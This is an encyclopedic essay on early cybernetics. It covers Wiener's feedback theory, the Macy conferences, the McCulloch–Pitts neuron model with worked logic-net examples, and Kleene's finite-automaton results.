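# Cybernetics and the Boundary Between Humans and Machines: Norbert Wiener's The Human Use of Human Beings and the McCulloch–Pitts Neuron

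## Wiener, McCulloch, Pitts and the science of cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded it in the 1940s on the observation that a hand reaching for a cigar and a gun turning towards an aircraft can both correct themselves by the same loop, in which the remaining error sets the next movement. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, explained that he took the name from *kubernetes*, the Greek for "steersman" and also the root of "governor". In the same decade as Wiener's founding work, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as switches that combine true and false values. Both ideas weakened the old boundary between people and machines, since it is harder to say how the two differ if they run on the same principles.

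### Three careers

Wiener (1894–1964) took his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919. He had wanted to do experimental biology, but short sight and clumsy hands ruled it out, according to McCulloch's *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*. During the Second World War he and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to climb, so the gun has to point at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, and Wiener developed a mathematical theory for predicting that position. After the war he refused military work. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked for one of his wartime papers for a guided missile project, Wiener turned him down in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947. Most of his scientific colleagues considered him at best an eccentric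 on subjects other than mathematics, according to Steve Heims's introduction to the 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

McCulloch (1898–1969) came to brain research from philosophy. As a student he told a teacher that he wanted to know what a number is and what a human being must be in order to know one. He went to medical school to find out how brains work, treated neurological patients in New York, and from 1934 did experiments at Yale with the Dutch physiologist J. G. Dusser de Barenne. *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) describes their method. They dabbed strychnine on a small patch of a monkey's cortex and recorded where electrical spikes appeared. If strychnine on patch A produced spikes at B, but strychnine on B produced none at A, the connection ran only from A to B.

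Alongside the experiments, McCulloch was looking for the smallest possible mental event, a "psychon", which would either happen or not happen. By his own account, he realised in 1929 that the pulse of a nerve cell might be such an event. Piccinini (2004) points out in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* that the only known records of this early project are passages in McCulloch's later autobiographical essays. McCulloch was also stuck, because he suspected that nerve cells connect in closed loops and could not make sense of a loop in which each event seemed to be its own ancestor.

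Pitts (1923–1969) had the mathematics to get past this. He attended classes at the University of Chicago without enrolling, never took a degree, and joined the group around Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who wanted to do for biology what mathematical physics had done for physics. In papers published in Rashevsky's journal in 1942 and 1943, Pitts worked out how activity in circuits of nerve fibres, including closed loops, settles down or fails to.

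The famous stories about his boyhood rest on much weaker evidence. Jerome Lettvin, his closest friend, recalled in an account published in 1998 that a gang chased the twelve-year-old Pitts into a library. Pitts stayed three days reading *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on logic, and then wrote to Russell about problems in it. Russell, in this telling, invited him to England. In a different story, printed by the writer Pamela McCorduck in 1979, Pitts was a penniless runaway of fifteen who fell into conversation in a Chicago park with an older man called Bert, who turned out to be Russell. Piccinini writes that Pitts attended a lecture by Russell at the university around 1938 and met Lettvin in the audience. Some of this may well be true, and Abraham does not think the versions entirely conflict. But it is all later testimony, and much of it comes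 from Lettvin, who also remembered getting a spoof theory of insanity into Rashevsky's journal with Pitts as co-author.

McCulloch moved to the University of Illinois in Chicago in 1941, but it is uncertain when he met Pitts. Abraham writes that Lettvin introduced them early in 1942, Piccinini puts the meeting around the end of 1941, and McCulloch remembered meeting Pitts at Rashevsky's seminar in 1941. Pitts was in his teens and McCulloch in his forties. Pitts lived with the McCulloch family for about a year, and by McCulloch's account he solved most of the problem of the loops with techniques McCulloch did not understand.

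McCulloch's connection to Wiener came through the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In May 1942 McCulloch attended a small invitation-only meeting on hypnotism and conditioned reflexes, where Rosenblueth presented ideas about goal-directed behaviour he had been developing with Wiener and Bigelow. The talk overshadowed the official agenda, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later claimed she had been too absorbed to notice she had broken a tooth.

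### The working vocabulary

Wiener's basic unit was the *message*, a pattern, not necessarily in words, that passes from a sender to a receiver. When he calls a kitten and it looks up, he has sent it a message, and when the hungry kitten wails, it sends him one. An order is also a message, which is why Wiener put communication and control into a single science. Whoever gives an order to a person or machine needs a signal back to know that it has worked.

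Wiener measured the information in a message as the negative logarithm of its probability, so a less probable message carries more information. He remarked that clichés are less illuminating than great poems. With logarithms to base 2, the result of a fair coin toss (probability 1/2) carries one unit of information, the name of the winner among eight equally matched horses (probability 1/8) carries three, and news that was certain beforehand carries none.

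*Feedback* means using the result of an action to correct the next action. A driver who finds the car drifting to the right steers it to the left, and the same habit works in a light car or a heavy truck. This correction is *negative* feedback because it reduces the error. Wiener contrasted feedback with the dancing figures on a music box, whose movements the clockwork fixes in advance, regardless of their surroundings.

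A *servomechanism* is a machine that uses feedback to reach or hold a set position or value. A car's cruise control, for example, compares the actual speed with the chosen speed and opens the throttle when the car slows on a hill. Wiener's example was a gun whose grease stiffens in the cold. A device measures how far the gun lags behind its ordered position and uses the difference to give it an extra push. If the push is too hard, the gun overshoots and the next correction sends it back. These swings can grow until the system is useless, so engineers have to limit the feedback.

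*Entropy* is a measure of disorder in physics, and in a closed system it tends to rise. Milk poured into coffee spreads evenly and does not separate again, because there are vastly more ways for the two to be mixed than apart. Wiener thought something similar happens to messages, since a command usually becomes less coherent in transmission and never becomes more so. He therefore treated information and organisation as opposites of entropy, and described living things as places where order increases for a time while the universe around them becomes more disordered. This is a looser idea than the one in physics. Wiener conceded in a footnote that some people doubted whether entropy and biological disorganisation were the same thing, and said that for the present he had to assume the difference was not fundamental.

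The *all-or-none law* says that a nerve cell either fires a full pulse or does not fire. A mousetrap works the same way, since too light a touch does nothing and any stronger touch releases the full force of the spring. McCulloch compared nerve cells with electrical relays. He put the delay before a cell's pulse at about half a millisecond and said that a cell can sometimes fire 200 times a second but usually fires closer to 20. That made nerve cells faster than electromagnetic relays but only about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes.

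A *digital* machine works with separate states, like an abacus, whose beads are each in one position or another. An *analogue* machine represents one quantity by another that varies smoothly, as a mercury thermometer represents temperature by the length of a column. A nerve cell looks digital because its pulses are all-or-none. But the frequency of those pulses varies smoothly, and Rashevsky, following mainstream physiologists, took frequency to be what mattered. Both sides in the argument over whether the brain is digital could therefore cite the same nerve cell as evidence.

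### The Macy conferences

Two papers published in 1943 gave the new field its theory. In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow explained purpose as feedback. In "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity", published that December, McCulloch and Pitts treated the firing of nerve cells as logic. McCulloch saw the two as parts of the same project. Piccinini quotes him telling a psychiatric society in May 1943 that systems like the nervous system necessarily show the things people call mental, "namely, ideas and purposes".

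The wider discussion began after the war. Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, paid for ten conferences, nine of them in a New York hotel and the last in Princeton. McCulloch chaired them. About twenty people attended regularly, including Wiener and Pitts, and more than forty others came as guests. The other regulars included the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologists Mead and Gregory Bateson, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie and the psychologist Kurt Lewin. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came three times as a guest. A shared interest in behaviour over substance made it possible for such a mixed group to talk to one another. The University of Illinois Archives quote the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a guest at one meeting, as saying that the question to ask about a thing in cybernetics is "what does it do?"

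At the first meeting, in March 1946, von Neumann described digital computers and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó described the nervous system. Wiener spoke on self-regulating machines and McCulloch on how nets of model neurons can carry out logic. Bateson asked whether a computer could learn, or learn to learn. The physiologist Ralph Gerard objected that the brain works much more like an analogue device than a digital one, and the group returned to that dispute for years. It came up again in October 1947, when Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, explained perception by continuous fields in the brain. McCulloch and Pitts attacked this as theory without evidence, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences.

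In March 1949, von Neumann challenged the McCulloch–Pitts model in a message to a conference he did not attend. He argued that the brain has too few neurons to account for human abilities, so some of the work must happen elsewhere, perhaps in the chemistry inside each cell. The physiologists liked the idea, but Pitts then showed that the calculation behind it was invalid, and the debate ended. At the same meeting, Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer from electrical engineering, complained that the conference title was too long and proposed "cybernetics" instead. Von Foerster later said that Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

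The group published no proceedings for the first five meetings, so accounts of them depend on notes, memories and a few summaries by McCulloch. A 27-page document from 1946, the American Philosophical Society's *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1*, survives among his papers.

Opinions of the conferences differ. In the 1960s, the biophysicist Max Delbrück recalled the one meeting he attended as "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". *The Cybernetics Group* (Heims, 1991) credits the series with a significant role in the development of American science, but finds that some of the participants' social science had "only a thin scientific veneer". McCulloch's *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* was only seven pages long.

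### Wiener's books

Von Foerster borrowed the word "cybernetics" from Wiener's technical book *Cybernetics* (1948), whose subtitle, *or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, defines the field. Wiener dedicated the book to Rosenblueth. In 1950 he published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a version for general readers with no mathematics and more about society.

In the 1950 edition, Wiener called the book a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings", by which he meant organisations where orders come down from above and nothing goes back up. It closed with an attack on American loyalty oaths and congressional committees. For the 1954 edition, he reorganised the book around the physics of chance and entropy, and most of the attack disappeared. Heims regrets the lost bluntness and connects the change with the political climate of the McCarthy years, when a publisher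 might well have preferred a safer subject. That is a reasonable guess, but he cites no letter or contract to support it. He adds that Wiener was busy with other projects and must have agreed to the changes.

In 1959, Wiener spoke to a gathering of scientists about the moral and technical consequences of automation, and *Science* printed the text in 1960. He returned to the ethical questions in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, which appeared in 1964, the year he died.

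### Two worries

One worry in these writings is that people and machines may not differ in kind. Wiener held that a living body and some of the newer machines are "precisely parallel" in how they use feedback to resist disorder. For his purposes, whether to call such a machine alive was a question about words. He did not think the two were identical, and he said that the chemical and spiritual processes of life need not be the same as anything in a machine. That leaves open which differences matter. Heims calls the effort to tell the human from the machine Wiener's "lifelong obsession".

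The other worry is that people may lose control of what they build. Wiener's first concern was who would own the results. In *Cybernetics*, written in 1947, he saw only "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of society might outweigh the new science's contribution to the concentration of power. By 1960 he also worried about the machines themselves, especially those that learn.

No single kind of evidence can settle either question. A proof about idealised nerve cells holds for any net that meets its assumptions, but only measurements on living nerves can show whether real cells meet them. A working machine proves that a mechanism can do a job, though an animal may do the same job differently. Much of what Wiener wrote about dignity and power is argument, which readers have to judge premise by premise, but parts of it also imply predictions that could prove wrong. Tests of AI systems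 show how particular systems behaved under particular conditions. Employment statistics show how many people held which jobs, but seldom why the number changed. What these men contributed to later AI is a separate question. Letters and citations can establish who read whom, but rarely what would have happened otherwise.

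## The 1943 theory that nerve cells compute logic

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, proved that networks of simple on-off cells can carry out a large class of logical operations. They also proved that logic can describe everything done by a network without closed loops. From this they concluded that the science of nerve cells could now explain the mind. The proofs for networks without loops hold, and computer designers still use the method behind them. The conclusion about the mind needs a further step that the proofs do not supply.

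### Psychons and networks

McCulloch wanted his psychon, which either happened or did not, to happen only if its cause had happened, so that its occurrence implied the cause. It was also to "propose" this to later psychons, and psychons were to combine into the equivalents of more complicated statements about earlier events. For example, if one psychon happens only after a flash of light and another only after a bang, a third that needs both amounts to the statement "there was a flash and a bang". Once McCulloch had identified psychons with nerve pulses, he could treat each pulse as a statement that the cell's trigger had occurred.

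Pitts was working on a different problem. Alston Householder, a colleague in Rashevsky's group, had studied circuits of nerve fibres under constant stimulation and worked out the steady activity they settle into. Pitts extended this analysis to activity that was still changing. He also solved a special case of the reverse problem, how to construct a network that produces a given pattern of activity. To keep the mathematics manageable, he assumed every fibre in a circuit takes the same total time to pass its signal on, and used that time as his unit of time.

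Piccinini points out that Pitts's own papers never describe the brain as a logic machine, so the logic was probably McCulloch's contribution. The joint paper kept Pitts's equal time steps and his two questions: what a given net does, and which net would do a given thing. But it followed individual pulses, whereas Pitts had calculated amounts of activity.

### The five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts listed five assumptions about nerve cells and the synapses, or junctions, where one cell acts on another:

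1. A cell's activity is all-or-none.
2. A fixed number of synapses must be active at nearly the same moment to fire a cell. This number does not depend on the cell's earlier activity or on where the synapses sit.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. Any active inhibitory synapse completely prevents the cell from firing at that time.
5. The structure of the net does not change.

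McCulloch and Pitts knew the fifth assumption was false, because learning changes the nervous system permanently. The second conflicts with their introduction, which describes how a cell cannot fire again for a moment after firing, then may become easier to fire than usual, then harder, before returning to normal. The third is an approximation. Pulses travel at less than one metre per second in thin fibres and more than 150 in thick ones, but thin fibres are usually short and thick ones long, so arrival times differ only slightly.

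The status of the fourth assumption is less clear. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that experiments had not yet shown whether inhibition blocks a cell outright or only makes it harder to fire, and they chose the first option for convenience. Piccinini, however, counts this assumption among those they admitted to be false. The notation also needs a common clock to keep all the cells in step, a condition missing from the list.

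McCulloch and Pitts argued that several of these choices make no difference to what nets can do. If an inhibitory synapse only raises the threshold by one, for example, an inhibiting cell can still block firing completely if it has so many synapses that no amount of excitation will reach the new threshold. Complete inhibition can likewise reproduce the effect of a raised threshold, but this takes extra cells and some extra time. They argued similarly that nets with fixed cells can reproduce the effects of fatigue and learning, though perhaps with a delay. These equivalences concern only behaviour, and McCulloch and Pitts stated explicitly that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

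### Logic from cells

Let N(t) be 1 if a cell fires at step t and 0 if it does not. Let E(t) be the number of excitatory synapses on the cell that are active at step t, I(t) the number of active inhibitory ones, and θ the threshold. The firing rule is then:

N(t) = 1 exactly when E(t − 1) ≥ θ and I(t − 1) = 0.

McCulloch and Pitts wrote that the excitation must exceed the threshold instead of reaching it, which only shifts the value of θ by one. A single cell is enough for each of the basic operations:

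| Operation | Synapses on the cell | Threshold | The cell fires at step t if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Excitatory from A | 1 | A fired at t − 1 |
| A OR B | Excitatory from A and from B | 1 | A or B or both fired at t − 1 |
| A AND B | Excitatory from A and from B | 2 | A and B both fired at t − 1 |
| A AND NOT B | Excitatory from A, inhibitory from B | 1 | A fired and B did not at t − 1 |

There is no cell for NOT on its own, because a cell that receives no excitation never fires. So a net without loops cannot respond to complete silence. McCulloch and Pitts proved that this is the only restriction. For any statement that combines facts about which inputs fired at which fixed times in the past using AND, OR and NOT, some net without loops will signal when it is true, provided that the statement is false when all the inputs are silent. With two inputs at one moment, 8 of the 16 possible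 yes-or-no rules meet this condition.

One of the eight is exclusive-or, which is true when A or B fires but not both. No single cell can do this. If A alone is enough to fire the cell and B alone is enough, then the two together are more than enough. The solution is to use three cells:

P(t) = A(t − 1) AND NOT B(t − 1)

Q(t) = B(t − 1) AND NOT A(t − 1)

R(t) = P(t − 1) OR Q(t − 1)

Suppose that A fires alone at step 1, both fire at step 2, B fires alone at step 3, and neither fires after that:

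| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

R fires at steps 3 and 5, in each case two steps after exactly one input fired. It does not fire at step 4, because at step 2 each input blocked the cell that the other was exciting.

The example also shows why the theory needs inhibition. Without it, an extra pulse could never stop a cell from firing, so no net could respond to A alone but not to A and B together. The computer scientist Manuel Blum recalled in *Notes on McCulloch-Pitts A Logical Calculus of the Ideas* that physiologists of the time objected that there was no evidence of inhibition in the cortex, but later found it.

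Both of Pitts's earlier questions now have answers for nets without loops. We can find out what a net does by writing down the rule for its output cell, then replacing each cell in that rule with its own rule until only inputs remain. This process must end because no path leads back to where it started. We can build a net for a given statement by working outwards from the innermost brackets and adding a cell for each operation.

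The mathematician Stephen Kleene reworked the theory in the summer of 1951 for RAND, a research organisation that served the US Air Force. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, Kleene (1951) showed that the answer can always come within two steps of the last relevant input, however complicated the statement. His method stores the recent inputs in chains of delay cells, gives each pattern that should count its own cell, and connects all of those cells to a final OR. This can require many cells. Two inputs over three steps can produce 64 patterns, and in one of Kleene's examples 40 of them count and so need a cell each, although a formula with two clauses covers them all.

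### Why a cold touch can feel hot

McCulloch and Pitts worked through one example from psychology. They wrote that a person feels heat if a cold object touches the skin for a moment, but feels only cold, "with no preliminary warmth, however transient", if it stays longer. They gave no source for this, and the three works in their reference list are all on logic.

Let H be a receptor for heat and C a receptor for cold. Two further cells stand for the sensations. For simplicity, the paper supposes that cold has to last for two steps before anyone feels it as cold:

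Heat(t) = H(t − 1) OR [C(t − 3) AND NOT C(t − 2)]

Cold(t) = C(t − 2) AND C(t − 1)

The net needs two cells in between. Cell a repeats the cold receptor's signal one step late. Cell b fires if a has just fired and the cold receptor has not, which means that the cold has stopped. The cold-sensation cell fires if a and the receptor have both just fired, and the heat-sensation cell fires after either b or the heat receptor. These are the steps at which each cell fires when the heat receptor is silent throughout:

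| Cell | Brief cold (step 1 only) | Sustained cold (steps 1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cold receptor C | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Cell a | 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Cell b | 3 | 5 |
| Cold sensation | never | 3, 4 |
| Heat sensation | 4 | 6 |

The brief touch works as intended, with heat at step 4 and no cold. The sustained touch gives cold at steps 3 and 4 with no warmth beforehand, but it also gives a flash of heat at step 6, after the object has gone. More generally, if the cold lasts from step 1 to step k, and k is at least 2, the cold sensation runs from step 3 to step k + 1 and the heat follows at step k + 3. The formulas therefore predict that people feel a moment of warmth whenever a cold object leaves their skin. McCulloch and Pitts did not mention this prediction, which does not fit the claim that people feel only cold from a sustained touch.

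The mistake is easy to repair. The heat clause should apply only if the cold lasted a single step, so it needs one more condition:

Heat(t) = H(t − 1) OR [C(t − 3) AND NOT C(t − 2) AND NOT C(t − 4)]

Adding one delay cell and one inhibitory synapse is enough to build it. The slip doesn't affect the theorems, because the original net does exactly what the original formulas require. It does show an advantage of the method. The description in words sounds complete, and only the formula reveals a consequence that anyone could check with an ice cube.

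McCulloch and Pitts concluded instead that what a person perceives depends on the wiring between the senses and the sensation. They did not claim that the net was the true cause of the illusion, and noted that other nets would produce it if the receptors worked differently.

### Nets with circles

Numbered time steps remove McCulloch's old puzzle about events that seem to be their own ancestors. Take a cell M with a threshold of 1 that receives one excitatory synapse from an input N and another from itself:

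M(t) = N(t − 1) OR M(t − 1)

If N fires at step 3, M fires at step 4 and at every step from then on. The pulse at step 5 comes from the pulse at step 4, which is a different event. The loop stores that N has fired, but not when.

Kleene explained why a theory of behaviour needs something like this. A net without loops can respond only to inputs from a fixed number of steps ago. If a step lasts half a millisecond, a man of 60 who acts on something that happened when he was 10 would need chains of more than a trillion cells, far more than a brain contains. Kleene imagined Solomon Grundy burning his hand on the stove on a Monday. Without loops, one net would keep him away from the stove on Tuesday, and a partly different net would have to do it on Wednesday.

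Loops can make a net with fixed wiring behave as if it had learned. In an example from the 1943 paper, a cell responds to one input from the start, but to a second input only after the two have fired together, much as Pavlov's dogs came to respond to a bell. The first time both inputs fire together, they start a loop of activity that lets the second input trigger the cell from then on. McCulloch and Pitts did not believe that animals learn this way. They regarded learning as a lasting change that can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma.

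The mathematics is much harder with loops, because working backwards from M leads to M again and never ends. The formulas have to refer to "some earlier time" without specifying which one. McCulloch and Pitts offered a general solution but admitted that they had presented part of the argument "very sketchily" for lack of space. Kleene found this half of the paper obscure. He then found what looked like a counterexample, a net whose output depends on two inner cells both having fired at the start, where the published formula seemed to allow for only one. He wrote that this "discouraged us from further attempts to decipher" that half of the paper, and he started over.

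His version has to specify the state in which a net starts, because otherwise M might have been firing for ever without any pulse from N. Kleene illustrated the danger with a story about robots built for the ships of the "Tuvian Navy". Each robot was to abandon ship if it had smelled no rat for three hours and then saw land. When the builders switched them on at a ceremony in harbour, the robots all jumped overboard moments later, because a net that has just started is in the same state as one that has sensed nothing for three hours.

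### Turing machines and finite automata

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, a finite control unit that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Turing argued that such machines can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. McCulloch and Pitts are often said to have proved that their nets are equally powerful. Piccinini quotes the neuroscientists Koch and Segev saying so in 2000. McCulloch himself helped spread the idea. In October 1948, for example, he wrote to a colleague that the paper showed the nets could compute "any computable number".

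In a short passage, McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a net equipped with a tape, and with the means to read and move it, could compute exactly the numbers a Turing machine can. Without a tape, they added, even nets with circles could compute only some of those numbers. They called these claims "easily shown" but gave no proof.

They were right about the limit, because a net has a finite number of states. A net with ten inner cells, each firing or silent, has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose it receives a run of pulses on input A, then a run on input B, and has to signal whether the two runs are equally long. If the run on A can have any length from 0 to 1,024 pulses, there are 1,025 possible lengths, so at least two of them must leave the net in the same state. The net will then respond identically to both, whatever arrives on B, and will get some cases wrong. Adding cells only lets the net handle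 longer runs before it fails. A Turing machine avoids this failure by writing the count on its tape.

Kleene worked out which input patterns the nets can detect. He defined a *finite automaton* as a machine with a finite number of parts, each with a finite number of possible states. The machine's present state and its inputs determine its next state. He then defined "regular events" as the input patterns one can build from fixed-length patterns by allowing either of two patterns, joining one pattern to another, or repeating a pattern any number of times. He proved that McCulloch–Pitts nets can detect every regular event and that no finite automaton can detect anything else. The nets are therefore exactly as powerful as finite automata. This result became standard when Kleene published it in 1956.

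One of his examples is the event that an input N has fired an odd number of times. As a finite automaton this needs two states, odd and even, and each pulse switches between them. Two cells in a net with circles can do the same:

P(t) = [P(t − 1) OR Q(t − 1)] AND NOT N(t − 1)

Q(t) = N(t − 1) AND NOT P(t − 1) AND NOT Q(t − 1)

Both cells are silent at the start. If N fires at step 1, Q fires at step 2. If N is silent at step 2, P fires at step 3 and keeps firing as long as N stays silent. When N fires a second time, it blocks P while P blocks Q, so both go silent. One of the two cells is firing after N has fired an odd number of times, and neither is after an even number. So two cells can track indefinitely whether a count is odd or even, although no net of any size can compare two runs of unlimited length.

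This limit does not count against the theory, since no real brain or computer has an unlimited memory of its own. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), Rabin and Scott named the nerve nets as one of the first definitions of a finite automaton. They thought finite machines come closer than Turing's to the idea of a physical machine.

### Von Neumann's use of the nets

The model was first used in practice in engineering. Von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (June 1945) set out the logical design of an electronic computer for the US Army. He compared its arithmetic unit, control unit and memory to the neurons that lie between the senses and the muscles, and its input and output to sensory and motor neurons. Citing McCulloch and Pitts, he ignored the more complicated behaviour of real neurons, as they had, and observed that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes could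 easily imitate the simplified version.

Von Neumann chose vacuum tubes over relays because they were faster. He put the reaction time of a relay at about ten milliseconds and that of a tube at about a thousandth of a millisecond. Since each tube would be either on or off, it was natural for the machine to calculate in binary. Adding two binary digits takes an exclusive-or for the sum digit and an AND for the carry, so 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. In the report, he goes on to design circuits for addition, multiplication and division from idealised on-off elements.

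The assumptions that were doubtful for nerves caused no trouble in machines. Von Neumann supposed that the nervous system has no common clock, but an engineer can install one. Engineers can also choose all-or-none parts and leave the wiring unchanged, so they could build machines to fit the simplified model of the brain. According to Piccinini, the technique survives in what computer engineers call logic design, where the small nets for AND and OR are called logic gates.

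### Every pulse a proposition

McCulloch and Pitts had aims beyond describing circuits. They closed the paper with a section called "Consequences", which discusses the theory of knowledge, psychology and psychiatry in about two pages.

Anyone who knows a net and its present state can calculate the next state, but usually cannot work out the previous one. If cell R in the exclusive-or net fires, then either A or B fired alone two steps earlier, but R's pulse is the same in either case. In nets with loops, the time of the earlier firing is uncertain too. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that our knowledge of the world is bound to be incomplete, and took the conflicting testimony of eyewitnesses as support. They were right about nets, but the testimony is weak support because witnesses also disagree when they stood in different places or were not paying attention.

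McCulloch and Pitts claimed that a full description of the net would provide everything psychology could ever achieve. They argued that a psychon, the smallest unit of mental activity, could be no less than the activity of a single neuron, and that since this activity was "inherently propositional", every mental event was about something. They also thought negative feedback circuits in the net explained purpose. They concluded that the "formal" and "final" aspects of mind, roughly its reasoning and its purposes, were "rigorously deducible from present neurophysiology".

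McCulloch and Pitts wrote that psychiatrists could take comfort in the conclusion that "for prognosis, history is never necessary". This follows if the psychiatrist knows the patient's net and its present state, as it would for any machine whose state determines what it does next. But they conceded a few lines later that behaviour does not reveal which net a person has. The patient's history may therefore be the best evidence available until someone can read the net directly.

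Piccinini objects mainly to the idea that a pulse is a proposition. By his account, McCulloch and Pitts simplified nerve cells until the relations between pulses matched the relations between statements in logic, and separately assumed that each pulse has a content, as a statement does. They seem to have thought that the match justified the assumption, and Piccinini calls this "dubious at best".

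The net for the heat illusion explains when one particular cell fires, but not why that firing should be a sensation of heat, because McCulloch and Pitts stipulated this before drawing any connections. The same wiring could switch on a warning lamp in a cold store, and nobody would say that the lamp's circuit feels warm.

McCulloch had a reply of sorts in a February 1943 letter to the physiologist Ralph Lillie, where he wrote that a neuron's activity is related to the outside world as a proposition is related to what it proposes. A neuron fires only if something triggered it, and in that sense its pulse reports the trigger. But on this view no pulse could ever be mistaken. The heat-sensation cell fires after heat and also after a brief touch of cold. If its pulse means whatever sets it off, then it means "heat, or a brief cold", which is true in both cases, so feeling heat after a brief cold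 would not be an illusion. To call the pulse mistaken, one has to say what it should have meant, and the wiring does not settle that. Piccinini notes that McCulloch never explicitly stated the problem of how mental states get their content, let alone solved it.

McCulloch and Pitts's argument about computation has a similar gap. They thought the limits of their nets gave a "psychological justification" for Turing's definition of what is computable, since no organism could compute anything more. That follows only if real brains have the same limits as the nets. Piccinini complains that later writers mistook their claim for a mathematical result about brains and used it as evidence that the brain is a computer.

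The proofs show that parts as simple as on-off switches, living or not, can combine statements, pick out patterns in time and hold a memory if they follow the model's rules. Before 1943, one could reasonably doubt this. Kleene modestly summarized what the result means for brains as "it could be this way", and thought it implausible that any one version of the model would fit real nerves exactly. Even a perfect fit would not identify the circuit behind a given ability, because McCulloch and Pitts proved that countless different nets satisfy the same formula.

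The theory also assumes that cells never make mistakes. McCulloch defended this assumption to Lillie, arguing that malfunctions belong to "a theory of error" and not to a theory of knowledge. Kleene considered it unrealistic for both nerves and machines. He also found it implausible that an organism would ever rely on a single cell for important information, as it does in the model, and suggested that running many copies of a net side by side would make it reliable.

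### How today's networks differ

Artificial neural networks still consist of simple units that excite and inhibit one another, but most of the 1943 rules no longer apply. A modern unit usually produces a graded value instead of a pulse or nothing. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. If two inputs have the values 1 and 0.6 and the weights 0.8 and −0.5, the total is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and a common type of unit would pass on 0.5. The negative weight reduces the output, whereas an inhibitory synapse in a McCulloch–Pitts net would have blocked it completely.

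The weights start at more or less random values, and a training algorithm adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the errors on a set of examples. Graded values make this practical because a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output, so the algorithm can calculate which direction reduces the errors. In an all-or-none net, a small change typically does nothing until it tips a cell over its threshold. Abraham observes that nobody has to supply an explicit logical description of what a modern network should do, since the pattern of connections contains it implicitly. McCulloch and Pitts had to write that description first, then derive the wiring from it.

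## The theory that purpose is feedback

When McCulloch and Pitts wrote that negative feedback explains purpose, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) had already published a fuller argument in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, in January of the same year. They argued that an animal or machine pursues a goal, in the sense most useful to science, when the remaining error controls what it does next. The paper has seven pages, no equations and no experiments of its own. Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", according to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. Its theory explains well how actions reach their targets and how they go wrong, but explains less well what makes a target a goal.

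*Teleology* is the explanation of things by their ends. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). By the 1940s scientists generally distrusted such explanations because they seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one, as if the drink a man is about to have caused him to reach for the glass. Feedback avoids this problem because the hand responds to its present distance from the glass. Rosenblueth and colleagues kept the word but restricted it to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. In this sense, a teleological system can be as deterministic as any other.

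### Behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study objects only by their inputs (outside events that change the object) and their outputs (changes the object makes in its surroundings). They called any change of an object in relation to its surroundings "behaviour". Since that covers nearly everything, they then divided behaviour in two, and one of the halves in two again, several times over:

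| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its output? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can one interpret the act as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal guide the act on its way? | Feedback, or "teleological" | Non-feedback: a frog striking at a fly |
| Does the object act on a forecast of where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

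Each question applies only to things that got a "yes" to the previous one. The frog is in the non-feedback class because it strikes too fast for a signal from its eye to reach its muscles in time to change the movement. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". The apparent solution is that the frog does need a signal from the fly, but gets it before the strike rather than during it.

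Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse only has to forecast the mouse's path, which is first-order prediction. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to forecast the paths of both the target and the stone, and using a bow or a sling takes a still higher order. They suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in the orders of prediction they can manage. That would make part of the boundary between humans and animals a matter of degree, but they offered no test of the suggestion.

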